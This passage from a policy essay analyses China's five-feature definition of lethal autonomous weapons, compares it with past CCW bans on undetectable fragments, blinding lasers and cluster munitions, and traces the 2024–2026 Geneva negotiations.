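Some developers might not have to change anything, because "evolution" is so vague. A commenter on the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* asks how the feature would apply to AI agents with an external memory, or to few-shot learning, in which a system learns a task from a few examples. In both cases the underlying model can stay the same while the behaviour changes. The learning must also exceed "human expectations", but China didn't specify whose. If an engineer writes in the design file that the weapon may develop in any direction, nothing it learns can exceed that engineer's expectations.

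### "Include but not limited to"

If a weapon must have all five of China's features to be unacceptable, the words "should include but not limited to" can only narrow the ban, because any further feature would be another condition. But the list may only be indicative, like a list of flu symptoms that not every patient has in full. A weapon with three of the features might then still be unacceptable.

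The phrase causes no such trouble in the American definition of autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood quote. There it introduces an example of a weapon the definition covers, one that its operator can override.

A sixth condition would raise the number of combinations to 64, and the ban would still cover only one. In paragraph 8, China also asked the GGE to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. Either distinction could supply a sixth condition. If "offensive" became a condition, a state could keep a weapon with all five original features by using it only to guard a border.

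Paragraph 12 refers to weapons with "all of the five characteristics", which suggests a closed list, and China's own explanation supports this. In July 2022 Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality might permit non-lethal weapons. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that China saw no problem with lethality, insisting that nobody could single out one feature because the five belonged together. This reply is the best evidence for the cumulative reading and largely rules out the indicative one, at least as China's view at the time.

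But the reply doesn't resolve Canada's concern, because if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a non-lethal weapon with the other four would not be banned. Stop Killer Robots also objects to the word "lethal", but on the grounds that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a characteristic of the weapon itself. China partly avoided that problem by referring to the payload.

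Some of the ambiguity may come from translation. An earlier version of the paper, China (2022), has the heading "Unofficial Translation", and the UN issued the August version in English only. A translator's mistake could easily explain "should include but not limited to". Still, the August version came out two weeks after the exchange with Canada, and both ambiguous sentences are in it unchanged. China may have submitted the text before the meeting, so the unchanged wording doesn't prove that it wanted the ambiguity.

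### Weapons in neither class

The tank-hunting drone with no radio link is in neither of China's two classes, and many other weapons would be in neither as well. Of the 32 possible combinations, 16 have a lethal payload, and China wanted the talks to concentrate on those. Only one of the 16 is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, people must be able to suspend it, and it must respect distinction. It may or may not learn, so at most two combinations are acceptable. That leaves at least 13 that are neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

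The rifle example shows why these 13 aren't 13 weapons. But some real weapons do fall in the gap, including the landmine and probably the original Harpy. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako argues that responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. China's ban doesn't cover such weapons, and its regulations don't cover some of them either.

Seven European countries avoided the gap in a paper for the same meeting in July 2022. As Acheson reports, they proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate "other" lethal weapons with autonomous features. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes the two-tier approach that most states could accept that year in similar terms, with limits on "all other" autonomous weapons. The word "other" means that any lethal weapon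 with autonomous features that isn't in the first class is automatically in the second. The European ban is narrow, and a commander somewhere in the chain might be enough for a weapon to escape it, but that weapon would still be regulated.

Two of China's statements make it hard to read its position as a ban on every weapon that fails its standard for acceptable ones, a generous reading that would turn a very narrow ban into a very broad one. China attached the duties in paragraph 14 to "such weapons systems", meaning the acceptable ones. It also told the meeting that a weapon must have all the features of an unacceptable weapon at once to count as one.

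### What existing law already forbids

China's ban covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately, and IHL already forbids almost all of these. Canada made a similar point about the European paper. Acheson reports that Canada objected to the word "should" for weapons that cannot comply with IHL, because states are already obliged not to use them.

The learning requirement makes the overlap worse. According to Lundgren and Wood, weapons that learn and alter their own programs in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing armies need before fielding them. China is a party to Additional Protocol I, as Mako notes, so it must already review new weapons under Article 36. An honest reviewer would have to reject the five-feature drone as indiscriminate, and would have trouble approving it even if it were not.

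The ban would still add to existing law, which leaves room for argument about where and how an army may use a crude weapon. A commander might claim that a drone that attacks anyone is lawful over a stretch of desert with only enemy troops in it, much as armies justify minefields that have fences and warning signs. An outright ban would end that argument. If it followed the blinding-laser protocol, as China suggested, it would also bar states from transferring the weapon to others. But nobody is known to have such a weapon, and an army that wanted one could avoid the ban by adding a stop command.

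### A ban made in advance

The best defense of China's ban is that it is meant for future weapons. On this view, it is not a flaw that no existing weapon meets the definition, because states can give up a weapon much more easily before anyone has bought it, trained with it or come to depend on it. The Chinese delegates who expected weapons with no human oversight to appear soon were making roughly this argument.

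Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody should design a definition of autonomous weapons so that no existing system meets it. They mean the basic definition that everyone uses in debate. A ban can cover weapons that don't exist yet, just as a law can prohibit human cloning before anyone has cloned a human. Their objection would apply much more to China's 2018 paper, where the five features described LAWS in general.

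The same three questions can test this reply. Coverage depends on whether anyone is likely to build such a weapon. Learning in the field is plausible, because an enemy keeps changing its camouflage and tactics, and a weapon that could adapt would be useful. Losing the radio link is plausible too, since enemies jam links. It is much harder to see why an army would want a weapon that shoots its own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. Perhaps a desperate government or a terrorist group would, but a terrorist group would not join the CCW.

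The most persuasive version of the reply is that an army could end up with such a weapon by accident. A drone that could recognize tanks might learn to attack buses after its communications link had failed. It would then be an indiscriminate weapon, perhaps only for an afternoon, though nobody had intended to make one. A treaty that made governments guard against that would be worth having even if no general ever ordered such a weapon.

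China's wording isn't very good at preventing the drone accident. Before the accident, the drone can tell tanks from buses, so it lacks one of the five features and the ban doesn't apply. The ban applies after the accident, but by then nobody can stop the drone. To prevent the accident, a rule would have to cover the drone while it still behaved properly, for instance because it learned and had no reliable stop command. China's test can't do that because it requires all five features at once.

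A ban made in advance also has to cover research, testing and manufacture, because there is no weapon to use yet. In 2018, China offered to ban only use. Under such a ban, a state could develop the learning drone, build a thousand of them, and install the stop command just before a war.

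## What earlier narrow weapon bans achieved

China's five-feature ban would cover no known weapon, but a narrow ban can still be worth having. The CCW's parties have adopted narrow bans before. In 1980 they banned fragments that X-rays can't detect, and in 1995 they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, which China names as its model. In 2011 they nearly adopted a weak ban on cluster munitions.

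### Fragments that X-rays cannot detect

CCW Protocol I, the *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments* (1980), is a single sentence prohibiting "any weapon the primary effect of which is to injure by fragments" that X-rays can't detect in the human body. Glass and plastic are the usual examples, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. Surgeons struggle to remove fragments they can't find, so such a weapon would add suffering without helping anyone win a battle.

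The words "primary effect" limit the ban to weapons designed to injure mainly with fragments of materials such as glass or plastic. A mine with a plastic body remains lawful if it injures mainly by blast or by metal fragments.

There is no good public evidence that any army had such a weapon in 1980. It's hard to rule out, because the negotiations of 1979 and 1980 left "hardly any meaningful public record", according to the article *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention*. But armies had little military reason to want one. Steel is denser than glass or plastic and generally makes better fragments, so an army would be accepting a worse weapon just to make surgery harder.

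No state is known to have closed a programme or destroyed a stockpile because of Protocol I. The protocol established that weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays can't detect cause unnecessary suffering, which existing law already prohibited in general terms. It may also have kept someone from developing such a weapon later, though nobody could show that. It is about as close to an empty ban as the CCW has, but it seems to have done no harm. Steel fragments were already common before 1980, and banning plastic ones did not make them more acceptable.

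### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers were a much more realistic prospect in 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published weeks before the negotiations, listed reported laser-weapon programmes in eight countries, including China, Russia, France and the United States. No country was believed to have begun full-scale production, but two weapons were close to it.

One was the ZM-87, a laser that the Chinese arms company Norinco had shown at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring. It was mounted on a tripod and weighed about 73 pounds. Norinco marketed it as a device "to injure or dizzy" eyes and said it could injure the naked eye at a range of two to three kilometres.

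The other was the American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which was mounted on an M-16 rifle. The US Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away, but classed it as a weapon against optical equipment. On 31 August 1995 the Pentagon approved a $16.8 million contract for prototypes, part of a plan to buy about 2,500.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), or Protocol IV, bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, and it defines them narrowly:

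- The weapon must be "specifically designed" to blind. A laser rangefinder that happens to blind someone is outside the ban, and the protocol expressly exempts blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect". Armies must still take feasible precautions against it, including training.
- The blindness must be permanent, so a laser that only dazzles is lawful.
- The weapon must be designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. This leaves out soldiers looking through binoculars, although binoculars concentrate the beam and make the injury worse.

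The ban covers lasers that have blinding as their only combat function "or as one of their combat functions", so a manufacturer can't avoid the ban by giving the weapon another function.

The ZM-87 was almost certainly covered by the ban, because its sales material advertised eye injuries. The LCMS probably wasn't. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind people would not affect the LCMS, because its primary effect was to disrupt optics. Yet Human Rights Watch could not see how the two weapons differed in effect. As written, the ban could therefore be largely and easily avoided by a company that changed how it advertised its weapon.

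The protocol's wording also closely followed American policy. On 1 September, the day after the LCMS contract, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", and most of that phrase appeared in the protocol six weeks later. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change of principle but thought Perry's statement was worded to protect every existing American laser programme.

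The Pentagon then cancelled the LCMS anyway on 12 October, one day before the conference adopted the protocol, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Army had already spent $23 million, and The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* attributed the decision to protests from human rights groups. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, Army official John Gresham also blamed public stigma, but insisted that the weapon was never meant for use against people. The Army kept some of the money to develop the weapon's target-finding function in another programme.

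This is good evidence that a narrow ban can have effects beyond its wording. In January 1995 the American delegation called any such protocol inadvisable. By October the US government gave up a weapon that the protocol would probably have let it keep. Strictly speaking, the campaign and the negotiations deserve the credit, because the protocol did not yet exist when the Pentagon decided.

The United States also lost fairly little by giving up the LCMS. By some estimates, it had spent more than $400 million on tactical lasers without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch had concluded from interviews with people in the programmes that these weapons had little military use, and Perry reportedly found few senior officers who wanted to blind people as a method of war.

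The protocol's effect on the ZM-87 is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) records that China praised the protocol for outlawing an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it, but Norinco had been advertising one a few months earlier. Such weapons may also have been used already, since American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

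Compliance since then looks excellent. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the ban by far the most successful on a new type of weapon. By then, no party had violated it, and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may have helped, even among states that never joined. Crootof puts more weight on how little states gave up. They knew exactly which weapon they were renouncing, and they could still use lasers to aim, dazzle or kill.

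Militaries have used dazzling lasers, including American forces in Iraq. If the lasers work as intended, this was a success for the ban, because dazzling, unlike blinding, is temporary. But in 1995 some eye specialists doubted that anyone could build a laser that dazzled without risking permanent damage. According to the Norinco brochure, the same device could cause temporary blindness at ten kilometres and eye injury at two or three.

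Oddly, the ban also forbids an army to use a laser designed to blind a soldier permanently but lets it use one that burns the soldier to death, provided that it obeys the rest of the law of war. The Just Security post *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* treats this as an anomaly and questions whether the special case against blinding was sound. Still, most of the lasers that stayed lawful were different weapons with different uses, and the protocol left armies no equally good way to blind people.

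### The cluster munitions draft of 2011

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode and can kill civilians decades later. Unlike blinding lasers, cluster munitions were already in many arsenals, and armies had used them in several recent wars.

In 2006, governments failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions in the CCW, so Norway started separate talks for any state willing to go further. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, says the United States then reversed its position and asked for CCW negotiations. Norway's talks produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join, and the CCW talks continued in the hope of binding them to some restrictions.

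The chair's text of the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) proposed banning all cluster munitions made before 1 January 1980, and newer ones unless they had at least one safeguard against leaving live submunitions behind, such as a self-destruct mechanism or a battery that runs down. It would have let states postpone most of the rule on newer munitions for eight years and then for another four. In the meantime, states could use munitions without a safeguard if the top operational commander in the area, or an authority with a political mandate, approved.

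A date is much easier to verify than "specifically designed". France's delegate said 1980 was meant to catch the first generation of these weapons, which could not destroy or neutralize themselves. But the date had little to do with harm. If a factory made the same bomb in 1979 and 1981, the draft would have banned the older one at once and given its owner up to 12 years to keep using the newer one.

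Like China's definition, the safeguard rule applied only when every condition was met, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding just one safeguard. Elsewhere in the draft, an annex exempted certain advanced munitions from the protocol if they met all five conditions, including having fewer than ten submunitions and an electronic self-destruct mechanism in each submunition. Requiring all five made the exemption hard to obtain, which strengthened the ban.

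The draft's supporters cited the size of the stocks it would affect. Phillip Spector, head of the American delegation, said the 1980 rule alone would ban over two million of America's more than six million cluster munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions. Siagian (2011), in *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions*, quotes his claim that this was more than the 2008 convention had banned for all its members combined. Ukraine said it would lose over 60 percent of its 700,000 tons. India noted that the draft would affect the states with more than 85 percent of the world's stock.

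Spector's comparison is doubtful if one counts submunitions. According to Grip's *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons*, Germany and Britain, both members of the 2008 convention, had declared 67 million and 39 million, so these two countries alone accounted for 106 million. The comparison may hold for whole munitions, since some contain far more submunitions than others.

The opponents' better reply was that the numbers measured the wrong thing. Munitions from before 1980 were near the end of their shelf life, and *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, in Arms Control Today, reports a diplomat's argument that banning them saved lives only if somebody had meant to use them. Campaigners added that recent attacks had involved newer types. They also distrusted the safeguards. Zach Hudson of Handicap International told Siagian that weapons used in Lebanon were supposed to fail less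 than 1 percent of the time but had failed 15 to 30 percent of the time.

The draft also added little for its main sponsor, the United States. American policy already required a commander's approval to use the less reliable munitions and was due to prohibit their use after 2018. A treaty would have made such limits harder to abandon. That mattered because the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

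On the last afternoon of the conference, 25 November 2011, the United States proposed amendments to save the draft. Many states had complained that rules on how to use cluster munitions would seem to authorize their use, so the amendments removed "use" from the main prohibitions and left rules on matters such as stockpiling. France called this a genuine concession. But Costa Rica, speaking for itself and 49 other states, answered that the new text "would not prohibit or regulate any form of use", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). It would also allow states to keep producing munitions known to cause unacceptable harm. The conference's president dropped the draft for lack of consensus.

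The American delegation could not easily have satisfied both complaints. If the draft regulated the use of newer munitions, it seemed to permit that use, and if it did not mention use, it left out the act that kills people.

### First step or seal of approval

Supporters of narrow bans argue that states can accept a modest rule now and widen it later, and that the rule makes the weapon less respectable in the meantime. Germany wanted the 2011 draft to be an "intermediary step" and asked for a clause committing states to work towards a full ban. Brazil thought the draft would be better than no obligations. The Irish government, already bound by the 2008 convention, told parliament that it also saw value in binding the states outside it (Oireachtas, 2012).

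The opposing view is that a narrow ban makes everything it leaves out look legitimate. Austria's Alexander Kmentt called the 2011 draft a request for a "seal of approval for continued use". Ecuador objected that for the first time a new humanitarian treaty would offer less protection than an existing one, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2012). At the same meeting, the Red Cross said that if the treaty accepted munitions with one safety feature, armies would probably invest in them for decades, even though such features often failed.

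France replied that a legal ceiling on gas emissions doesn't legitimize pollution up to that level. I'm not sure the comparison helps, because the owner of a factory just below the ceiling will usually tell the neighbours that it complies with the law. France also acknowledged that, since the main users of cluster munitions would not join the 2008 convention, its political force lay in the stigma it attached to the weapons. A second treaty listing acceptable cluster munitions would threaten that stigma.

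Israel's stronger reply was that states outside the 2008 convention had no specific limits on cluster munitions, so the draft could only add restrictions for them. The draft also expressly left the duties of the convention's members unchanged, so it would not have weakened any state's legal obligations. The dispute was over whether the lost stigma would do more harm than the new limits would do good, and nobody had a good way to measure that. France called the decision to reject the draft a gamble.

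The early evidence was mixed. Grip describes strong reactions when Spain confirmed that it had sold cluster munitions to Libya. Grip also describes export limits in Singapore and the United States, although neither had joined the 2008 convention. But production and marketing continued, and the United States was still approving possible sales.

The laser protocol supports the claim that a narrow ban can stigmatize a weapon, but it gives much less support to the claim that states will widen the ban later. In 2001 the CCW's parties extended the convention to civil wars, for states that accept the change. They have not extended the laser protocol to dazzlers or to lasers aimed at people using binoculars, nor have they expanded Protocol I, which is still one sentence long.

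Landmines are a better example of a narrow rule being widened, though this happened outside the CCW. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the CCW strengthened its rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban them, so states that considered the rules insufficient negotiated a full ban.

The cluster munitions draft is the best case for the legitimization argument, partly because a stronger treaty already existed in 2011 and a weaker one could undercut it. No stronger ban existed when states negotiated on lasers in 1995, and even a limited protocol moved the law forward, because American military lawyers had until then considered it lawful to blind soldiers deliberately.

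### What makes a narrow ban bite

The laser protocol was narrow, but it covered a weapon that somebody was trying to sell, while the ban on plastic fragments covered nothing anyone is known to have wanted. The cluster munitions draft covered millions of real weapons, but many were old stock that their owners were unlikely to use. The number of weapons banned is therefore a poor measure of a ban without some idea of what armies would otherwise have done with them.

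A narrow ban's effect also depends on the easiest way to comply with it. Replacing a blinding laser with a dazzler should save people's sight, but replacing a 1979 cluster bomb with a 1981 one makes no one safer. Adding a self-destruct mechanism falls somewhere in between, depending on how often it works.

China's proposal does poorly by this standard, even though it is modeled on the laser protocol. No company is known to be selling a weapon that it would cover, and a developer could easily avoid the ban by adding a stop command, which would leave the weapon just as indiscriminate. China's 2022 paper also names a class of "acceptable" weapons, which the laser protocol does not. In this it is closer to the cluster munitions draft, with its list of permitted types, and it carries a similar risk of being treated as approval of those weapons. The risk is smaller for now because there is no stronger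 treaty on autonomous weapons to undercut.

Crootof doubts that the laser precedent would help even a much better ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof lists twelve conditions that tend to make weapon bans succeed, and finds that only public campaigning clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use these weapons, which have unique capabilities, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. A ban on China's five-feature weapon would fit the conditions much better, since the weapon is indiscriminate and no army depends on it. States would probably comply with such a ban almost perfectly, much as they have with the ban on plastic fragments.

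## How the Geneva text changed from 2024 to 2026

While China kept to its five features, the GGE was writing a much broader description of autonomous weapons. In 2023 the CCW's parties had given the group three years to formulate elements of a possible instrument. In 2024 the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, offered it a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of talks.

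After the August 2024 session, Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group could hardly be further from a meaningful agreement. Two years later the group adopted a text by consensus, but the text had lost several safeguards by then.

### The draft of December 2025

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS covers far more weapons than China's definition. The original Harpy is a LAWS under the draft's wording, although its operators choose the radar frequencies it looks for. The tank-hunting drone with no radio link, which belonged to neither of China's two classes, is also a LAWS. Adding a stop command is the easiest way to take a weapon outside China's definition, but the draft would still cover it.

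The draft also took up some of China's five features, but treated each separately. It said that states should make sure that they can deactivate a LAWS in good time or that it can destroy or neutralize itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The lack of any way to stop a weapon was therefore a fault even if the weapon had none of the other features. These provisions were weak because the word "should" made them recommendations rather than requirements.

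### What a system "is capable of"

When the GGE's last session opened on 31 August 2026, China asked to narrow the characterization of LAWS, by then paragraph 25 of the draft report. It wanted to delete the sentence saying that a system still fits the description even if people have set its potential targets, because it thought this might cover ordinary missiles. It also wanted the paragraph to state that LAWS are designed to kill people. These requests appear in the automatic transcript of that morning's meeting, which is not an official record (United Nations, 2026).

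China proposed exact wording in the afternoon, according to the next transcript from the United Nations (2026). A system would count as a lethal weapon only if it was "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China wanted to exclude, for example, a device for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances.

That worry is reasonable, but China's wording would have excluded much more than flares. Israel built the Harpy to destroy radars, and the maker of a tank-hunting drone could say that it attacks tanks and that the crew's death is incidental. Both weapons could stay outside the definition without any changes.

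In den Bosch refused, reminding China that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun turned out to be extremely good at destroying tanks. Switzerland had warned that morning that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. India preferred "designed to" but did not insist, and pointed out that the words "primarily designed to" in the CCW protocol on incendiary weapons had already caused disputes.

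The chair nearly reintroduced a purpose test by accident. To end an argument about the phrase "functionally integrated", the chair proposed components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target", which omitted the word "can". Ireland noticed that this might describe what the components were for rather than what they could do. India liked the new wording for much the same reason, since it seemed to avoid the choice between "designed to" and "can". Britain, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all asked for "can" to be restored.

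Delegates also argued about lethality, the first of China's five features. Russia proposed the words "causing death to a person", while the United States, South Korea and India favoured "with lethal force". Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon took off a civilian's limb but did not kill them. The chair answered that a separate subparagraph already keeps a system with lethal capability inside the characterization even when it only injures people or damages objects.

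On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, the chair stated the capability test for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of attack, and that the group had considered purpose-based proposals but had not adopted them. He asked for comments, and nobody objected. A spoken understanding is weaker than a sentence in the report, but a government that later argues for a purpose test will have to explain why it did not object then.

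### A column of tanks or any tank

Paragraph 25 also added an exclusion that was not in the December draft. A system is not a LAWS if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". Brazil understood this as excluding fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have used for decades and which fly on their own to a target that a person has chosen.

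The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that a government could read the word "group" to mean tanks in general. A drone that circles over a valley and hits any tank would then fall outside the characterization, because soldiers had chosen tanks as its targets. Pakistan warned that, on that reading, the exclusion would undo the sentence before it and the characterization would capture "very little".

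Both would have accepted wording that made each individual target specific. Russia would not, because it wanted a weapon to be able to attack a group as a whole without anyone first identifying each member.

The chair settled the point on 4 September by explaining that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the system is still a LAWS. A drone sent against a column of twelve tanks that a scout has just reported is therefore not a LAWS, but it would be one if it were sent to hit any tank in the valley.

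This distinction is sensible, but it may be easy to get around. An army could describe a category as if it were a formation, for instance "the armoured force in the northern valley", and outsiders would rarely see the order.

Brazil was concerned that a munition aimed at a specific tank column might search for hours or even days, by which time the tanks could be parked in a town. It wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also chose the time and circumstances of the attack, and the chair offered the words "and the moment of engagement".

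Türkiye objected that a second condition would make it harder for systems to fall outside the definition. Pakistan supported the addition for that reason. Singapore objected that nobody launching a torpedo at a moving ship can fix the moment when it will hit. The understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September explains what a group is but doesn't mention time.

### Bans that mostly repeat existing law

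Paragraph 25 prohibits nothing by itself, as Pakistan reminded the group, so the fair comparison is between China's ban and the GGE's prohibitions.

The December draft's main ban covered LAWS that could not be used lawfully. The draft also prohibited using LAWS when their effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and it prohibited attacks on civilians. Any one of these grounds was enough, so a drone that attacks everyone it meets would be prohibited even if it had a stop command.

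The GGE's bans therefore cover more than China's and are harder to evade, but they add little to IHL. In 2023 the group agreed that states must not use weapons they cannot use in compliance with IHL, a conclusion that Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) called circular.

The rule about effects is the most likely to add something to existing law. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do could not use it, even if it might hit only soldiers. The ICRC (2026) singled out this prohibition in August when it asked states to keep the draft's bans. But the words "as required by IHL" tie the rule to existing law, so a government that thinks the law demands little foresight can read the ban as demanding little too.

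The text could still have settled arguments about what existing law means, but it settles very little for Türkiye because, besides its reservation about the word "must", Türkiye stated before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Other governments may take the text more seriously, but each could make the same reservation.

For comparison, the ICRC (2026) proposed two rules that even an accurate, controllable and otherwise lawful weapon could break. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a farmhouse where soldiers are sleeping. Sri Lanka and the Holy See also asked for a ban on systems that target people.

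On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer, the draft's only ban that went beyond use. He told a session that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already had (United Nations, 2026). He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The draft was left with only prohibitions on use, which is also all that China offered in 2018.

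### The last day of the September session

On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the group would agree on anything. The chair had the official clock stopped so the session could run past its deadline. The session ended in the early hours of 5 September, and UNODA lists the result as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

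The group had paid for its consensus with deletions. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the adopted report:

- no longer refers to design and development;
- covers only IHL, where earlier versions covered international law as a whole;
- leaves out ethical considerations;
- leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

It attributes the changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays more detail from the Washington Post. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text that day, with the cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts. The diplomats also removed a provision that people should review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

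Türkiye, like the two countries, wanted a weaker text. It had complained on the first day that references to international law in general went too far. There was also a legal argument for some of the cuts, since the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms in the paragraph on testing and reliability as agreed terms of international humanitarian law. He had kept that paragraph in his draft of 3 September because many other delegations considered it important.

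This case is weaker than it looks for the United States. The Washington Post reports that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has provisions similar to the deleted ones. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, repeats this and adds that President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June. The United States may not have wanted to endorse rules in Geneva that it was about to rewrite at home.

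Tan's report covers the American and Russian deletions at some length but doesn't mention that China had tried to narrow the definition four days before.

Still, more survived than many had expected in 2024. The report includes a broad characterization, an affirmation that the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it a week later. In the same United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had put forward "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the report.

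### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report left the next step to the CCW's review conference in November. By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The draft mandate from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, allowed a year more, with 15 days set aside in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

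The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, but under the consensus rule that was not enough. Løvold, reporting from Geneva, recorded how the proposed mandate shrank:

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
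| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The pro-treaty states made most of these concessions themselves, hoping to win Russian and US support. By 2:00 on Saturday they had already given up the promise of a binding treaty. Russia still objected to "negotiate", and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions" too. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had gradually weakened the text earlier in the week, but Russia held out at the end.

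The verb dropped from the CCW mandate may matter less than the nouns that were dropped. In 2019 a UN resolution sponsored by Russia set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty, but that mandate specified a convention. The new CCW mandate specifies only "an instrument", which could be a protocol or a list of suggestions, and no longer requires it to prohibit anything. The 128 parties will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any of them can then refuse to make the result binding.

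One argument for accepting such a mandate is that an instrument's effectiveness depends on states' readiness to accept it. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to care about these weapons, had made this point to the GGE in August. But the majority gave up the content of the mandate and got no commitment from Russia or the United States in return. Løvold concludes that states serious about the matter will have to pursue it outside the CCW.

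### What China accepted

China joined the consensus in September. A week later it welcomed the report, said it supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the convention, and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. At the same meeting Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. China was much friendlier in tone, but it had not joined the 39 states that on 31 August called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

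In November, reporters did not blame China for the outcome. Løvold names Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, mentions China and Iran alongside European and NATO states and attributes the collapse to Russia. These accounts are consistent with China being open to a protocol, but they don't show what China would have wanted it to ban.

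China accepted paragraph 25 without abandoning its 2022 definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper had left open what LAWS are, so China could agree to a very broad characterization and still keep its narrow ban. The prohibitions in the September report also add little to China's obligations, since they largely repeat law that already binds it.

China did show some flexibility. It asked for a purpose test twice in one day without success, yet it didn't block the report, though it could have. It also didn't mention the five features in either intervention, although a debate about the definition of LAWS would have been a natural place for them. Perhaps China has stopped using them to describe LAWS in general, as its 2022 paper implied. It may also have thought that a report with no legal force was not worth fighting over.

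Negotiating prohibitions would have revealed more about China's position, because other states could then have asked it to accept a wider ban. Russia's refusal in November meant that China did not have to answer. If the talks reach a list of banned weapons before 2028, China will have to decide whether to keep insisting on the word "all".

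## How a state could endorse an AI red line without being bound by it

Governments have spent years in Geneva arguing over a text on autonomous weapons, but AI red lines are at an earlier stage. Scientists and campaigners have published broad ones, and governments have mostly responded with general statements about human control. If negotiations begin, a government that dislikes a broad red line can ask for a narrower definition, as China did for weapons, and then support the result instead of opposing the red line.

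### What scientists and campaigners have proposed

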